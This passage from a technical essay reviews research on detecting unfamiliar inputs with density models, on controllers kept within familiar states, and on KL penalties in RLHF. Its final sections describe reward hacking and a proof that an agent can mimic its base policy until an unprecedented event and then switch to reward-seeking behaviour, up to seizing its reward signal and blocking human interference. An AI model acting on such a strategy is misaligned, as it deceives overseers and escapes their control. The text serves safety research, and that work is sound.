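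Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show when unfamiliar inputs that score higher on average will score higher in nearly every pair. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, the chance that an unfamiliar input outscores a familiar one is at least 1 − σ²/μ², where μ is the average gap between their scores and σ² is the sum of the two scores' variances. In the Gaussian example, this chance is at least 99.6 per cent. A typicality test would easily flag the samples from *Q*, because they lie about 15.8 from the centre.

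Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem reasoned that CIFAR-10 has more entropy than SVHN because its images are more complex, but they did not measure either entropy, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Kim and Yoon later tested the idea by adding faint random noise to the SVHN images, which must increase their entropy. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. This is good evidence that simplicity drives the reversal. But noise also changes how far the images diverge from the model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from that of divergence. The identity also cannot be used to tell whether the model was at fault, because it holds for bad models as well as good ones.

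Splitting the average log-likelihood into entropy and KL terms helps explain the likelihood-ratio corrections. Subtracting the average log-likelihood under a background model *b* from that under the model *m* cancels *H*(*Q*) and leaves KL(*Q* ‖ *b*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *m*). The score then also depends on the background model, so an unfamiliar dataset that fits the background badly can still get a high ratio.

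The identity also shows how the typicality test can miss unfamiliar data. The test measures only the sum of entropy and divergence, and an unfamiliar dataset with lower entropy and higher divergence than the training data can have exactly the same sum.

### Changing the coordinates

Switching from centimetres to metres multiplies every density by the same factor, so it doesn't change how inputs rank by density. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) consider uneven changes of scale, which can put inputs in any order.

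Suppose a sensor reading *x* between 0 and 1 has density 2*x*. A reading of 0.9 has density 1.8, nine times the density at 0.1. Now suppose the software stores *z* = *x*² instead. Nothing is lost, because anyone can recover *x* by taking the square root. The new density is

*p*(*z*) = *p*(*x*) / |d*z*/d*x*| = 2*x* / 2*x* = 1.

Every reading now has the same density, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between them. Storing *x*⁴ would reverse the original order. The density would then be 1/(2*x*²), which is 50 for a reading of 0.1 and about 0.6 for a reading of 0.9.

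Squaring flattens this density because *x*² is its cumulative distribution function, the probability of a reading below *x*. The same construction, applied to one coordinate at a time, flattens almost any continuous density in any number of dimensions. Typicality fails along with density because all points of a flat distribution have the same log-density, so every point is typical.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. For practically any scoring of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates makes the densities equal those scores. In two or more dimensions, another change can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So a developer who has mapped the data onto a perfect standard Gaussian still does not know that the anomalies lie where the density is low.

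Developers seldom choose coordinates with anomalies in mind. Camera sensors, image processing and downsampling all affect how a scene becomes a row of numbers. Le Lan and Dinh generate a picture with a few white pixels among nearly black ones. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but they fall within such a narrow range of colour values that their true density is about 0.001, the same as for the black ones. The only pixels with a lower density, 0.0001, are a dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

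They conclude that, given unlimited data, a sound detector should give the same verdicts under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. According to a commentary from appliedAI TransferLab, this principle was the main reason reviewers for a machine-learning conference rejected the work, which a journal later accepted. TransferLab agrees with the reviewers and offers a counterexample. In it, physicists know that particles' states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. Their instrument can only compare particles, so for each one they record the fraction of others with a lower state. These fractions are spread evenly wherever the interval lies, so no amount of data will locate it. A detector that obeyed the principle would have to do equally badly when given the states themselves.

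I think the objection succeeds against the principle but leaves the mathematics standing.

A density score always depends on a choice of coordinates, which the engineer has to justify. According to the commentary, the score works when anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are spread widely through the space. Images of house numbers fail the last condition because they are concentrated in a small region of simple pictures.

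A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for this reason, but they note that the background density is in effect a guess about the anomalies. They also acknowledge that their proofs do not directly apply to discrete inputs, whose probabilities stay the same under relabelling. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still ranks the house numbers too high, so a change of coordinates cannot fully explain the failure.

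### High density with almost no probability

The accounts so far concern the density of the data. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) instead ask how the density a model has learned can be high for pictures the model never generates. Their answer uses *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while staying among similar inputs. A point on a sheet of paper has two such directions, and a point on a thread has one.

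They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model of a sheet and a distant thread. Both have a spread of 1 in their long directions and a tiny thickness *t*, and the thread has a small share *w* of the total probability. The sheet is thin in one direction, so the density in its middle is proportional to 1/*t*. The thread is thin in two, so its density is proportional to *w*/*t*², which is higher than the sheet's whenever *t* is smaller than *w*. If *w* is one in a million and *t* is one in a hundred million, the thread is 100 times as dense as the sheet, yet only one sample in a million comes from it.

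This also explains why the reversal happens with simple pictures but not complex ones. Simple pictures take up so little volume that a model can give them a very high density while assigning them almost no total probability. Complex pictures take up much more volume, so at the same density they would account for much of the model's probability and would appear among its samples.

Kamkari and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that accepts a picture only if its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are both high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the picture. The detector raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.073 to 0.951 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Unlike several earlier corrections, it did not worsen detection where likelihood already worked,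 and a flow trained on SVHN kept its AUROC of 0.987 against CIFAR-10. With diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in small steps, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944. However, the flow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.655 against CelebA.

The geometry shows that such regions can exist, but not why training should put them where the house-number images are. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels.

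### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute failures of out-of-distribution detection to the models, but their paper, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, begins with a theorem that applies even to a detector with perfect knowledge of the training distribution. Any such detector reduces each input to a score, and many different inputs usually share the same score. An unfamiliar distribution can therefore make some of these inputs more likely and others less likely without changing the distribution of scores. The detector then does no better than chance at telling that distribution from the training distribution.

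In two dimensions, for example, one can take samples from a standard Gaussian and slide each along a circle around the centre until it reaches a diagonal line. The samples now form a line instead of a round cloud, but each is still the same distance from the centre and so has the same density. Both the density test and the typicality test therefore do no better than chance. The theorem implies that a claim to detect unfamiliar inputs means little unless it specifies which ones, though detectors may still be useful in practice.

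Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, a typical sequence of 1,000 tosses has about 750 heads. The typical set therefore excludes the sequence of 1,000 heads, even though it is 3^250 times as probable as any particular sequence with 750. Replacing one of the typical sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability cannot be the reason for preferring the typical set. This is correct, but the typical set is still useful in practice. For example, someone who suspects that the coin has two heads will want a test that detects 1,000 heads in a row, and checking whether the sequence is typical does this.

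Zhang and colleagues base their main argument on the assumption that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however many pictures one drew. They consider this reasonable but admit that nobody can test it. If it holds, house numbers lie outside the support of the true distribution, where density is zero, and a perfect model would reject them all. A change of coordinates would not alter this, because zero density stays zero.

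If the supports overlap, a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density score from the exact model has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −3 reaches about 0.92, because it ranks nearly every input by how far to the right it lies. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and fitted a rougher Glow to its samples. The rougher model separated those samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true one. They count such results as evidence against overlapping supports, but this evidence is weak because an assumption can be true and still have unwelcome consequences.

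Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the pictures would make the supports overlap. That overlap would make the true density of house numbers positive, but the density would have to be high to explain the observed reversal. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 levels in each of its 3,072 values. The house number's log-density would then be about 600,000 nats below that of an ordinary photograph.

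Such an error can have little effect on a model's fit to its training data, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million familiar pictures, and there are 10,000 unfamiliar ones. A model that moves just over 1 per cent of its probability to the unfamiliar pictures gives each of them a higher probability than any familiar one, but its average log-likelihood on familiar pictures falls by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar pictures, the loss is about 0.0001 nats.

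The same reasoning applies to the measured gap of about 3,300 bits between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. A model can produce that gap without generating house numbers if they occupy a region more than 2^3,300 times smaller than the photographs do, or roughly one halving for each colour value. That is plausible because there are far more textured pictures than smooth ones.

### What the evidence settles

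The Gaussian example and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues show that even a perfect density model can fail. For the house numbers, though, estimation error seems the better explanation. Even Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that poor fit is part of the problem. They concede that if the supports do not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, which real models do not.

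Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause because their models also assign lower likelihoods to their own generated samples than to unfamiliar pictures. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so this does show that density can fail without any estimation error. But bad estimation may have created the models' dense regions. Kamkari and colleagues themselves assume that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, in which case the true density has no such region around the house numbers. Their account is best read as a description of the form the estimation error takes.

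The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true one, so that they knew the true density. They made outliers by setting half of the autoencoder's hidden variables to zero. As the Gaussian example predicts, these outliers had a higher true density than ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 samples also gave the outliers higher density. An energy-based model, a type that had sometimes ranked house numbers correctly, separated the two groups much less clearly. So a model that ranks outliers low may be estimating the density wrongly. The experiment shows that even the true density can mislead for a distribution that resembles photographs, but it doesn't establish this for photographs themselves.

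Wang and colleagues also found the reversal in a plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10, which scored 0.02 against SVHN. They took this as a reason to doubt that some peculiarity of deep models causes the reversal, but a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so the result is just as compatible with estimation error. They also used the same Gaussian to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and checked whether the prediction errors were correlated, which they should not be for familiar pictures. This test scored 0.95, so the fitted model contained the information needed to reject SVHN's house numbers, even though its likelihood did not reveal it. On a harder task, separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 classes with clearly different content, the test scored only 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest designing a detector for each problem, using what is known about the likely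 outliers.

The estimation account is less reassuring to a safety engineer than it sounds. Ordinary training maximizes a model's average log-likelihood on familiar pictures, and correcting the error may improve that average by a hundredth of a nat or less. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error in a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, but they had to use MNIST digits during training to teach the model to give them low likelihoods. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

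## Controllers confined to states common in their data

Even with an accurate density score, the typicality argument holds only if something keeps the system in high-scoring states. A robot cannot do this by rejecting low-scoring inputs, as an image filter does, because it is already in the state being scored.

A rule that forbids unlikely actions one step at a time can still let an agent reach a state where every available action is rare, as happened to the cleaning robot in the loading bay. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares such rules to a drone that checks only whether its next move will hit something. The drone flies towards a tree because the space directly ahead is clear, and by the time it is one move away, it can no longer turn. Kang calls the states just before the crash "irrecoverable" because they are safe in themselves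 but every continuation leads to a crash.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in two simulations, one of a robot crossing a room around an obstacle and one of a car driving through a corridor with four sharp turns. The one-step filter sampled 200 random actions and replaced each command with the closest one that was common enough in the demonstrations. If none was, it let the original command through. The paper's own filter learned a *barrier function*, which is positive on demonstrated states and negative elsewhere, and blocked actions that would reduce the function's value too quickly. The table gives the percentage of time spent in collision, which for the robot includes time outside the room.

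| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 81.0 |
| One-step density, loosest threshold | 35.6 | 21.9 |
| One-step density, strictest threshold | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Barrier function | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The strictest one-step filter also changed the commands much more than the barrier function did. It did worse even though it had access to the simulator's true state, while the barrier function had only camera images.

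### How a Lyapunov density model looks ahead

In control theory, a *control Lyapunov function* gives every state an energy level, such that some action always keeps the energy from rising. A system that starts at low energy can therefore stay there. The *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) of Kang and colleagues applies this idea to unfamiliarity. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows action *a* in state *s*, with no randomness, and let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the density of that pair in the data. A continuous function *G* is an LDM if it meets two conditions for every *s* and *a*:

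1. *G*(*s*, *a*) ≥ −log *P*(*s*, *a*).
2. Some next action *a*′ satisfies *G*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *a*′) ≤ *G*(*s*, *a*).

So *G* is at least as high as the pair's own unfamiliarity, and the agent can always continue without *G* rising.

To prove the main theorem, choose a density level *c* and allow only pairs with *G*(*s*, *a*) ≤ −log *c*. Every allowed pair then has a density of at least *c*, by condition 1, and leads to a state with at least one allowed action, by condition 2. An agent that starts with an allowed pair can therefore keep the density of its state-action pairs at *c* or above forever. Control theorists call such a set of pairs *control-invariant*.

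A function with very high values everywhere can meet both conditions while forbidding everything. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the least restrictive LDM, which is

*G*(*s*₀, *a*₀) = min over *a*₁, *a*₂, … of [ max over *t* ≥ 0 of −log *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

The formula takes the unfamiliarity of the least familiar moment in each possible future. *G* is the smallest of these values.

Nobody can list every infinite future, so Kang and colleagues compute *G* by repetition. They start with *G* = −log *P* and keep applying the backup rule

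new *G*(*s*, *a*) = max { −log *P*(*s*, *a*), min over *a*′ of *G*(*f*(*s*, *a*), *a*′) }.

Each round carries information about dead ends back one step. The values provably converge to the formula wherever it is finite. Since the rounds are computed in advance, the controller only has to compare *G* with a threshold when it runs.

The controller's remaining freedom depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed the LDM for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards if left alone. The agent could maintain a high density only in a very small region when the recorded actions were random and centred on zero, but could do so in most of the dense region when the data came from a controller that stabilised the system.

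### A corridor with two ends

Kang and colleagues use a small example to show that looking a few steps ahead does not fix the density rule. An agent starts at position 0 on a line of whole numbers. Each action is a whole number that is added to the agent's position and is also its reward, so moving right gives more reward. A planner looks two steps ahead and requires each planned action to have a probability of at least 1/6.

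In the data, the agent went either left or right from 0 and kept going for two steps. At −2 it stayed put. At 2 it chose at random among many actions, here 1,000 of them, so each is rare. The table shows how *G* changes under the backup rule, using natural logarithms:

| Position and action | Probability | *G* at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, stay | 1/6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
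| −1, left | 1/6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0, left | 1/6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0, right | 1/6 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 8.70 |
| 1, right | 1/6 | 1.79 | 8.70 | 8.70 |
| 2, stay | 1/6,000 | 8.70 | 8.70 | 8.70 |

The other 999 actions at position 2 are just as rare and lead to positions with no data at all.

From 0, two steps left and two steps right both meet the planner's requirement, and going right earns more. But at position 1 the only recorded action is to go right again, and at position 2 every action is rare. A planner that looked three steps ahead would avoid this mistake, but it would make the same mistake in a longer corridor. Kang and colleagues prove that for any planning horizon, the density rule fails on some dataset, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly. They report that such planners typically look as few as 10 or 20 steps ahead, far fewer than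 a full task takes.

With the LDM, a threshold of 1/6 allows only pairs with *G* of at most 1.79. This rules out a first move to the right. The agent goes left twice and then stays at −2, and the probability never falls below 1/6.

Kang and colleagues do not say whether any position in their example is harmful. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot, and −2 is the spot in front of a fire exit where the cleaners always left their trolley. The probabilities and movements are unchanged, so the numbers in the table stay the same and the theorem still holds. It now guarantees that the robot can block the fire exit forever without doing anything unfamiliar. At a threshold of 1/6 the robot must block it, because the only action allowed at each step moves it towards the exit. If position 2 is an empty storeroom, the short-sighted planner leaves the familiar region but does no harm. The definition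 of an LDM uses only *P* and *f*, so information about harm can enter only through the data.

### Hopping, landing and blood sugar

Kang and colleagues tested LDMs on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to reach a chosen pad, and an insulin controller had to hold a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The hopper data contained about 8.5 million steps and the lander data about 1.65 million, both from trained experts with random noise added to their actions. The glucose data contained a million steps from a standard feedback controller.

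For each task, they trained a model of the dynamics on the same data. At every step, the planner sampled at least 1,000 random actions, discarded those that broke the constraint, and chose the remaining action with the best predicted result. If no action satisfied the constraint, a learned fallback policy chose the action that came closest to satisfying it.

The experiments compared the LDM with an ordinary density threshold, a limit on the disagreement among five dynamics models, and no constraint. Each method ran with five random seeds, and the comparison used median rewards. The LDM did best on all three tasks. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, and the other two constraints came in between.

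The hopper's behavior depended on the threshold, which Kang and colleagues expressed as the percentage of the training data below it. At 0 the hopper fell over, at 50 it hopped to its target, and at 100 it stood still. Standing still was familiar because the experts' recordings included stopping, but it did not achieve the task. Kang and colleagues describe the threshold as a way for the user to trade protection against model errors for flexibility.

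The planner looked only one step ahead in all three tasks, so the density threshold did not account for later steps. The corridor example proves that a planner with a longer horizon can fail, but these experiments don't show how often a ten-step density planner would fail on a hopper.

Kang and colleagues also could not directly measure whether an agent had left the training distribution. They counted failures instead, such as a fall or a dangerous glucose level, because their data were concentrated in non-failing states. In such data, unfamiliar states and unsafe states largely coincide, so the tests cannot separate familiarity from safety. Separating them would require data in which some common states are harmful, as in the corridor with the fire exit. Castañeda and colleagues likewise used collisions as a proxy for leaving the distribution, because their data contained no collisions.

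To make training more robust in the hopper and lander tasks, Kang and colleagues manually gave low density labels to the points where an episode had ended early. This taught the LDM to avoid these failures, however common they were in the data. The ordinary density constraint appears to have used the density model's scores without these labels, so part of the LDM's advantage on those two tasks may come from the labels rather than from looking ahead. The glucose task had no such labels, which makes it a cleaner test of looking ahead.

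### When the model is only approximately right

The theorem assumes that the designers know *P*, *f* and *G* exactly. In practice they learn all three from data. As Kang points out, an LDM can itself be subject to the distribution shift it is meant to prevent.

Kang and colleagues bound the resulting error in *G*, averaged over the data. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as training repeats the backup rule. The other is the error from fitting *G* in a single round, multiplied by two factors. The first factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount that gives less weight to distant steps. This factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second factor, called *recoverability*, measures how much density can change along a path. Kang and colleagues define it as the largest ratio by which density can rise, but their proof uses it to limit how far density can fall. A limit on the fall makes more sense, because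 errors at rare states carry back to the common states that lead to them. The two ratios can differ, so I would not rely on the exact constant.

When a controller is constrained by the learned LDM, some sequence of actions is still guaranteed to keep the density above a certain level, but that level falls as the errors grow, and it falls faster when the threshold is low. A discount also weakens the guarantee over time. With the discount of 0.9 used in the glucose task, a threshold of e⁻⁵ guarantees a density of only about e⁻⁵⁰ after 22 steps, even without any errors. This is still better than a density threshold, which guarantees nothing beyond the planning horizon.

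These bounds also assume that the density model's error never exceeds a fixed amount. That amount would have to be very large for image models that assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. The inputs in these experiments were easier to model, with 15 numbers each for the hopper and three for the glucose task.

A robot that uses a camera usually relies on a *world model*, which compresses images into a compact code and predicts how the code will change. Errors in these predictions can make a dangerous future look familiar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model had no data from inside a forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would immediately be back in a familiar,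 safe place. In a related test, a safety filter that used only the density of predicted states recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Scoring each state together with the action raised this to 87 per cent. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, and making the filter more cautious when they differ.

Seo and colleagues repeat Kang and colleagues' caveat that a model is not guaranteed to be accurate on in-distribution inputs. An agent could follow a Lyapunov density model (LDM) perfectly and still crash because its dynamics model is wrong about a state that is common in its training data.

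### Where the safety comes from

Castañeda and colleagues state that their method needs every demonstration to be safe, and that none may pass through a state from which failure is already unavoidable. They discarded any robot trajectory that hit the obstacle or left the room, and they collected the driving data by hand. The demonstrator decides what counts as safe, so the filter keeps the system near behaviour that someone has already judged harmless.

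Many recordings include mistakes, so Seo and colleagues treat known failures and unfamiliar situations as separate dangers. In one of their simulations, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 attempts, both safe and unsafe, with the failures labelled. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

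| What the filter avoids | Failed (%) | Succeeded (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 58 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar situations, after training only on successes | 28 | 71 | 1 |
| Labelled failures | 30 | 68 | 1 |
| Both labelled failures and unfamiliar situations | 20 | 72 | 8 |

A filter trained only on successes treats every failure as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues describe this as the approach of both LDMs and in-distribution barrier functions. This filter prevented about a third of the failures, so familiarity was useful. Adding the labels raised that to about half. The comparison is imperfect because the filter trained only on successes also had less data for learning the dynamics. The combined filter measured unfamiliarity by the disagreement among several models. A version that used density instead failed 24 per cent of the time.

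Other recent methods also supply information about safety separately. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) restricts an agent to actions that are safe with high probability, but this requires knowing which states are safe, in addition to the recorded data. One version of *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains an imitation policy only on transitions that never visit unsafe states. That policy may still give some probability to states outside the data, so the method does not treat it as strictly safe and uses it only to constrain another policy.

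### Steering a trained agent with imagined futures

An LDM needs its own training. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, adapt the idea to an agent that has already been trained and leave its weights unchanged. Their agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which generates actions and predicted states in sequence. Before the agent acts, the method takes these steps:

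1. The agent imagines several futures from its starting state.
2. The method finds the least familiar moment in each future and selects the future where that moment is least bad.
3. It takes a short segment leading up to that moment and gives it to the agent as a prompt, much as a user gives a language model an example to follow.
4. The agent imagines several more futures from this prompt. The method selects the one that most often satisfies a Lyapunov condition from one step to the next, and takes the final prompt from it.

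The familiarity score is an estimate of how often the agent itself would visit each state and action, based on imagined futures.

Han and colleagues tested the method on twelve navigation and pushing tasks, where agents incur a cost for touching hazards. A normalised cost of 1 means the agent has used its whole safety budget. For a transformer already trained with cost information, the prompts reduced the average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 and left the average reward almost unchanged. The cost fell on nine tasks and rose on three. With the prompts, it was still above 1 on three tasks. Imitating only safe demonstrations gave a lower average cost of 0.602, but less than half the reward.

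Han and colleagues say a method based on familiarity can improve safety because the expert demonstrations in their data "naturally concentrate in safe regions". They tested walking and hopping robots trained on either expert or medium-quality data. With expert data, the prompts reduced the humanoid robot's failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent. With medium-quality data, its failure rate fell only from 97 to 87 per cent, and the hopper failed in every episode with or without the prompts. These results fit the explanation, but they could also arise because agents trained on worse data are less skilled.

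The mathematics depends on the same assumption, that frequent actions have low cost. Han and colleagues define a region of sufficiently frequent states and actions and say that staying inside it satisfies the safety budget. But an action that the agent takes constantly, at the maximum cost each time, also meets the frequency condition. Their probabilistic guarantee limits the chance that the selected imagined future leaves a region defined by familiarity, so it doesn't separately limit cost. Imagining more futures tightens this guarantee in theory, but going from 5 to 100 increased the cost on one of the navigation tasks.

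Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on data density rather than explicit cost limits, and suggest adding explicit safety signals. They also compare it with FISOR, which trains a new policy with an explicit safety objective. FISOR had the lower cost on 13 of the 14 tasks they compared and the higher reward on seven.

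## Reinforcement learning held close to a base model

Designers of language models usually penalise unfamiliar behaviour instead of forbidding it. A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which response people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to the base policy, which is the model before this last stage.

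Developers need the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can predict preferences well on the responses it learned from but become unreliable once reinforcement learning has shifted the policy towards other responses. The policy may then produce repetitive or wordy text that scores highly but that people dislike, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

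*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty for departing from the base policy becomes unreliable for a capable agent when that policy only imitates the people the designers trust. The agent can then stay close to the imitator and still do things those people would never do.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of response *y* under the base policy and *R*(*y*) its reward. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

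π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief about good responses and the reward as evidence.

The formula multiplies the base probability, so a response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, whatever its reward. An unlikely response can still become likely if its reward is high enough. Suppose a harmful response has a base probability of one in a million, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other response. With β at 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 2 per cent. With β at 0.05, training multiplies its odds by e²⁰, and its probability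 rises above 99 per cent.

Some designers set a total KL budget instead of a price. To raise the probability of an event from *p* to *r*, an agent must spend at least

*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] nats.

Making a one-in-a-million event certain therefore takes 13.8 nats. But one nat can raise its probability to about 9.5 per cent, so even a tight limit can let a rare event become far more common.

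Other measures of closeness can be worse. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a limit of 1 per cent on this distance, an agent can spend 1 per cent of its time on something the base policy never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. This is a serious flaw when bad behaviour earns the highest reward.

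### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The guarantee about impossible outcomes refers to the base policy. Designers care about the people it imitates, and KL divergence does not carry over from one to the other. Suppose the office cleaners never unplug the server, but a robot trained to imitate them unplugs it one time in 200. Further training leaves this policy unchanged. Then

- KL(cleaners ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats
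- KL(new policy ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(new policy ‖ cleaners) = ∞

The imitator is an excellent model of the cleaners, and the new policy is identical to the imitator. Yet the new policy is infinitely far from the cleaners, because it sometimes unplugs the server and they never do. The distance would still be infinite with a better imitator that unplugged the server only once in a million times. This is the two-outcome proof of Cohen and colleagues.

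Designers cannot simply train the imitator on KL(learner ‖ expert), the divergence that matters. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations let one calculate KL(expert ‖ learner) but not the reverse, because the learner has no access to the expert's probabilities.

If the base model unplugs a server only one time in 200, but the reward happens to favour unplugging it, a KL budget of 5.3 nats lets the agent do so every time.

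More data increases the KL divergence needed to make an agent take an action that people never took, but only slowly. Suppose the imitator's training data shows people in the same situation *n* times, and they never take some action. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events not yet seen, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that they take it next time. Making the action certain then requires a divergence of 6.9 nats after 1,000 observations and 13.8 nats after a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the divergence.

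### An unprecedented event and a short program

Even this slow protection can disappear in situations that the data do not cover. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator considers every program that might be producing the trusted people's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The imitator then raises the weights of programs that predict the actions well and lowers the rest. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

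The proof builds a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward at a limited KL cost.

1. Choose an event *E* that has never happened before and has a short description.
2. Write a program that searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target just below the maximum.
3. Take any program in the imitator's mixture and add an instruction to behave as before until *E* happens, then run the search. Let Δ be the number of extra bits this takes. They describe *E*, the reward function, the target and the search itself.
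4. The modified program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Until *E* happens, the two make identical predictions, so the evidence cannot change this ratio.
5. The same is true of every program in the mixture, so the modified programs together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight. Once *E* happens, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.
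6. The KL divergence from the imitator to be paid for is thus at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

The published theorem has a slightly looser constant, but the argument is the same. The bound holds even if the trusted people behaved perfectly, because the imitator cannot determine how they would have behaved after *E*. The bound also does not grow with the number of actions the agent takes afterwards. An agent with a fixed lifetime budget can copy the base policy until *E*, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it on the switch.

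Concluding that high reward is dangerous requires a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If the highest reward comes from harmless behaviour, the theorem does not imply danger.

The bound may also be large in absolute terms. If the extra instructions took only 100 bytes, Δ would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem guarantees only that a budget of 555 nats would be enough for the constructed policy, so a smaller budget might block it. But a limit of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 555 nats after 55,500 actions. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per token (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step).

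More training data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that anything still new takes longer to describe. That description length grows extremely slowly. Each step an agent takes is new in one respect, because the step count has never been so high, and some step counts are easy to describe. Step 2²⁰ comes just after a million steps, and a program can identify it by the exponent 20, which has five binary digits. The exponent for step 2⁴⁰, just after a trillion steps, has six, so a million times as much experience adds only about one bit to the description.

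Cohen and colleagues use step counts to prove a more general result, that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event could be arbitrarily far in the future, possibly long after the agent is no longer in use, but the step count always reaches its next power of two by the time it doubles.

### The teacher who stopped talking

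Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

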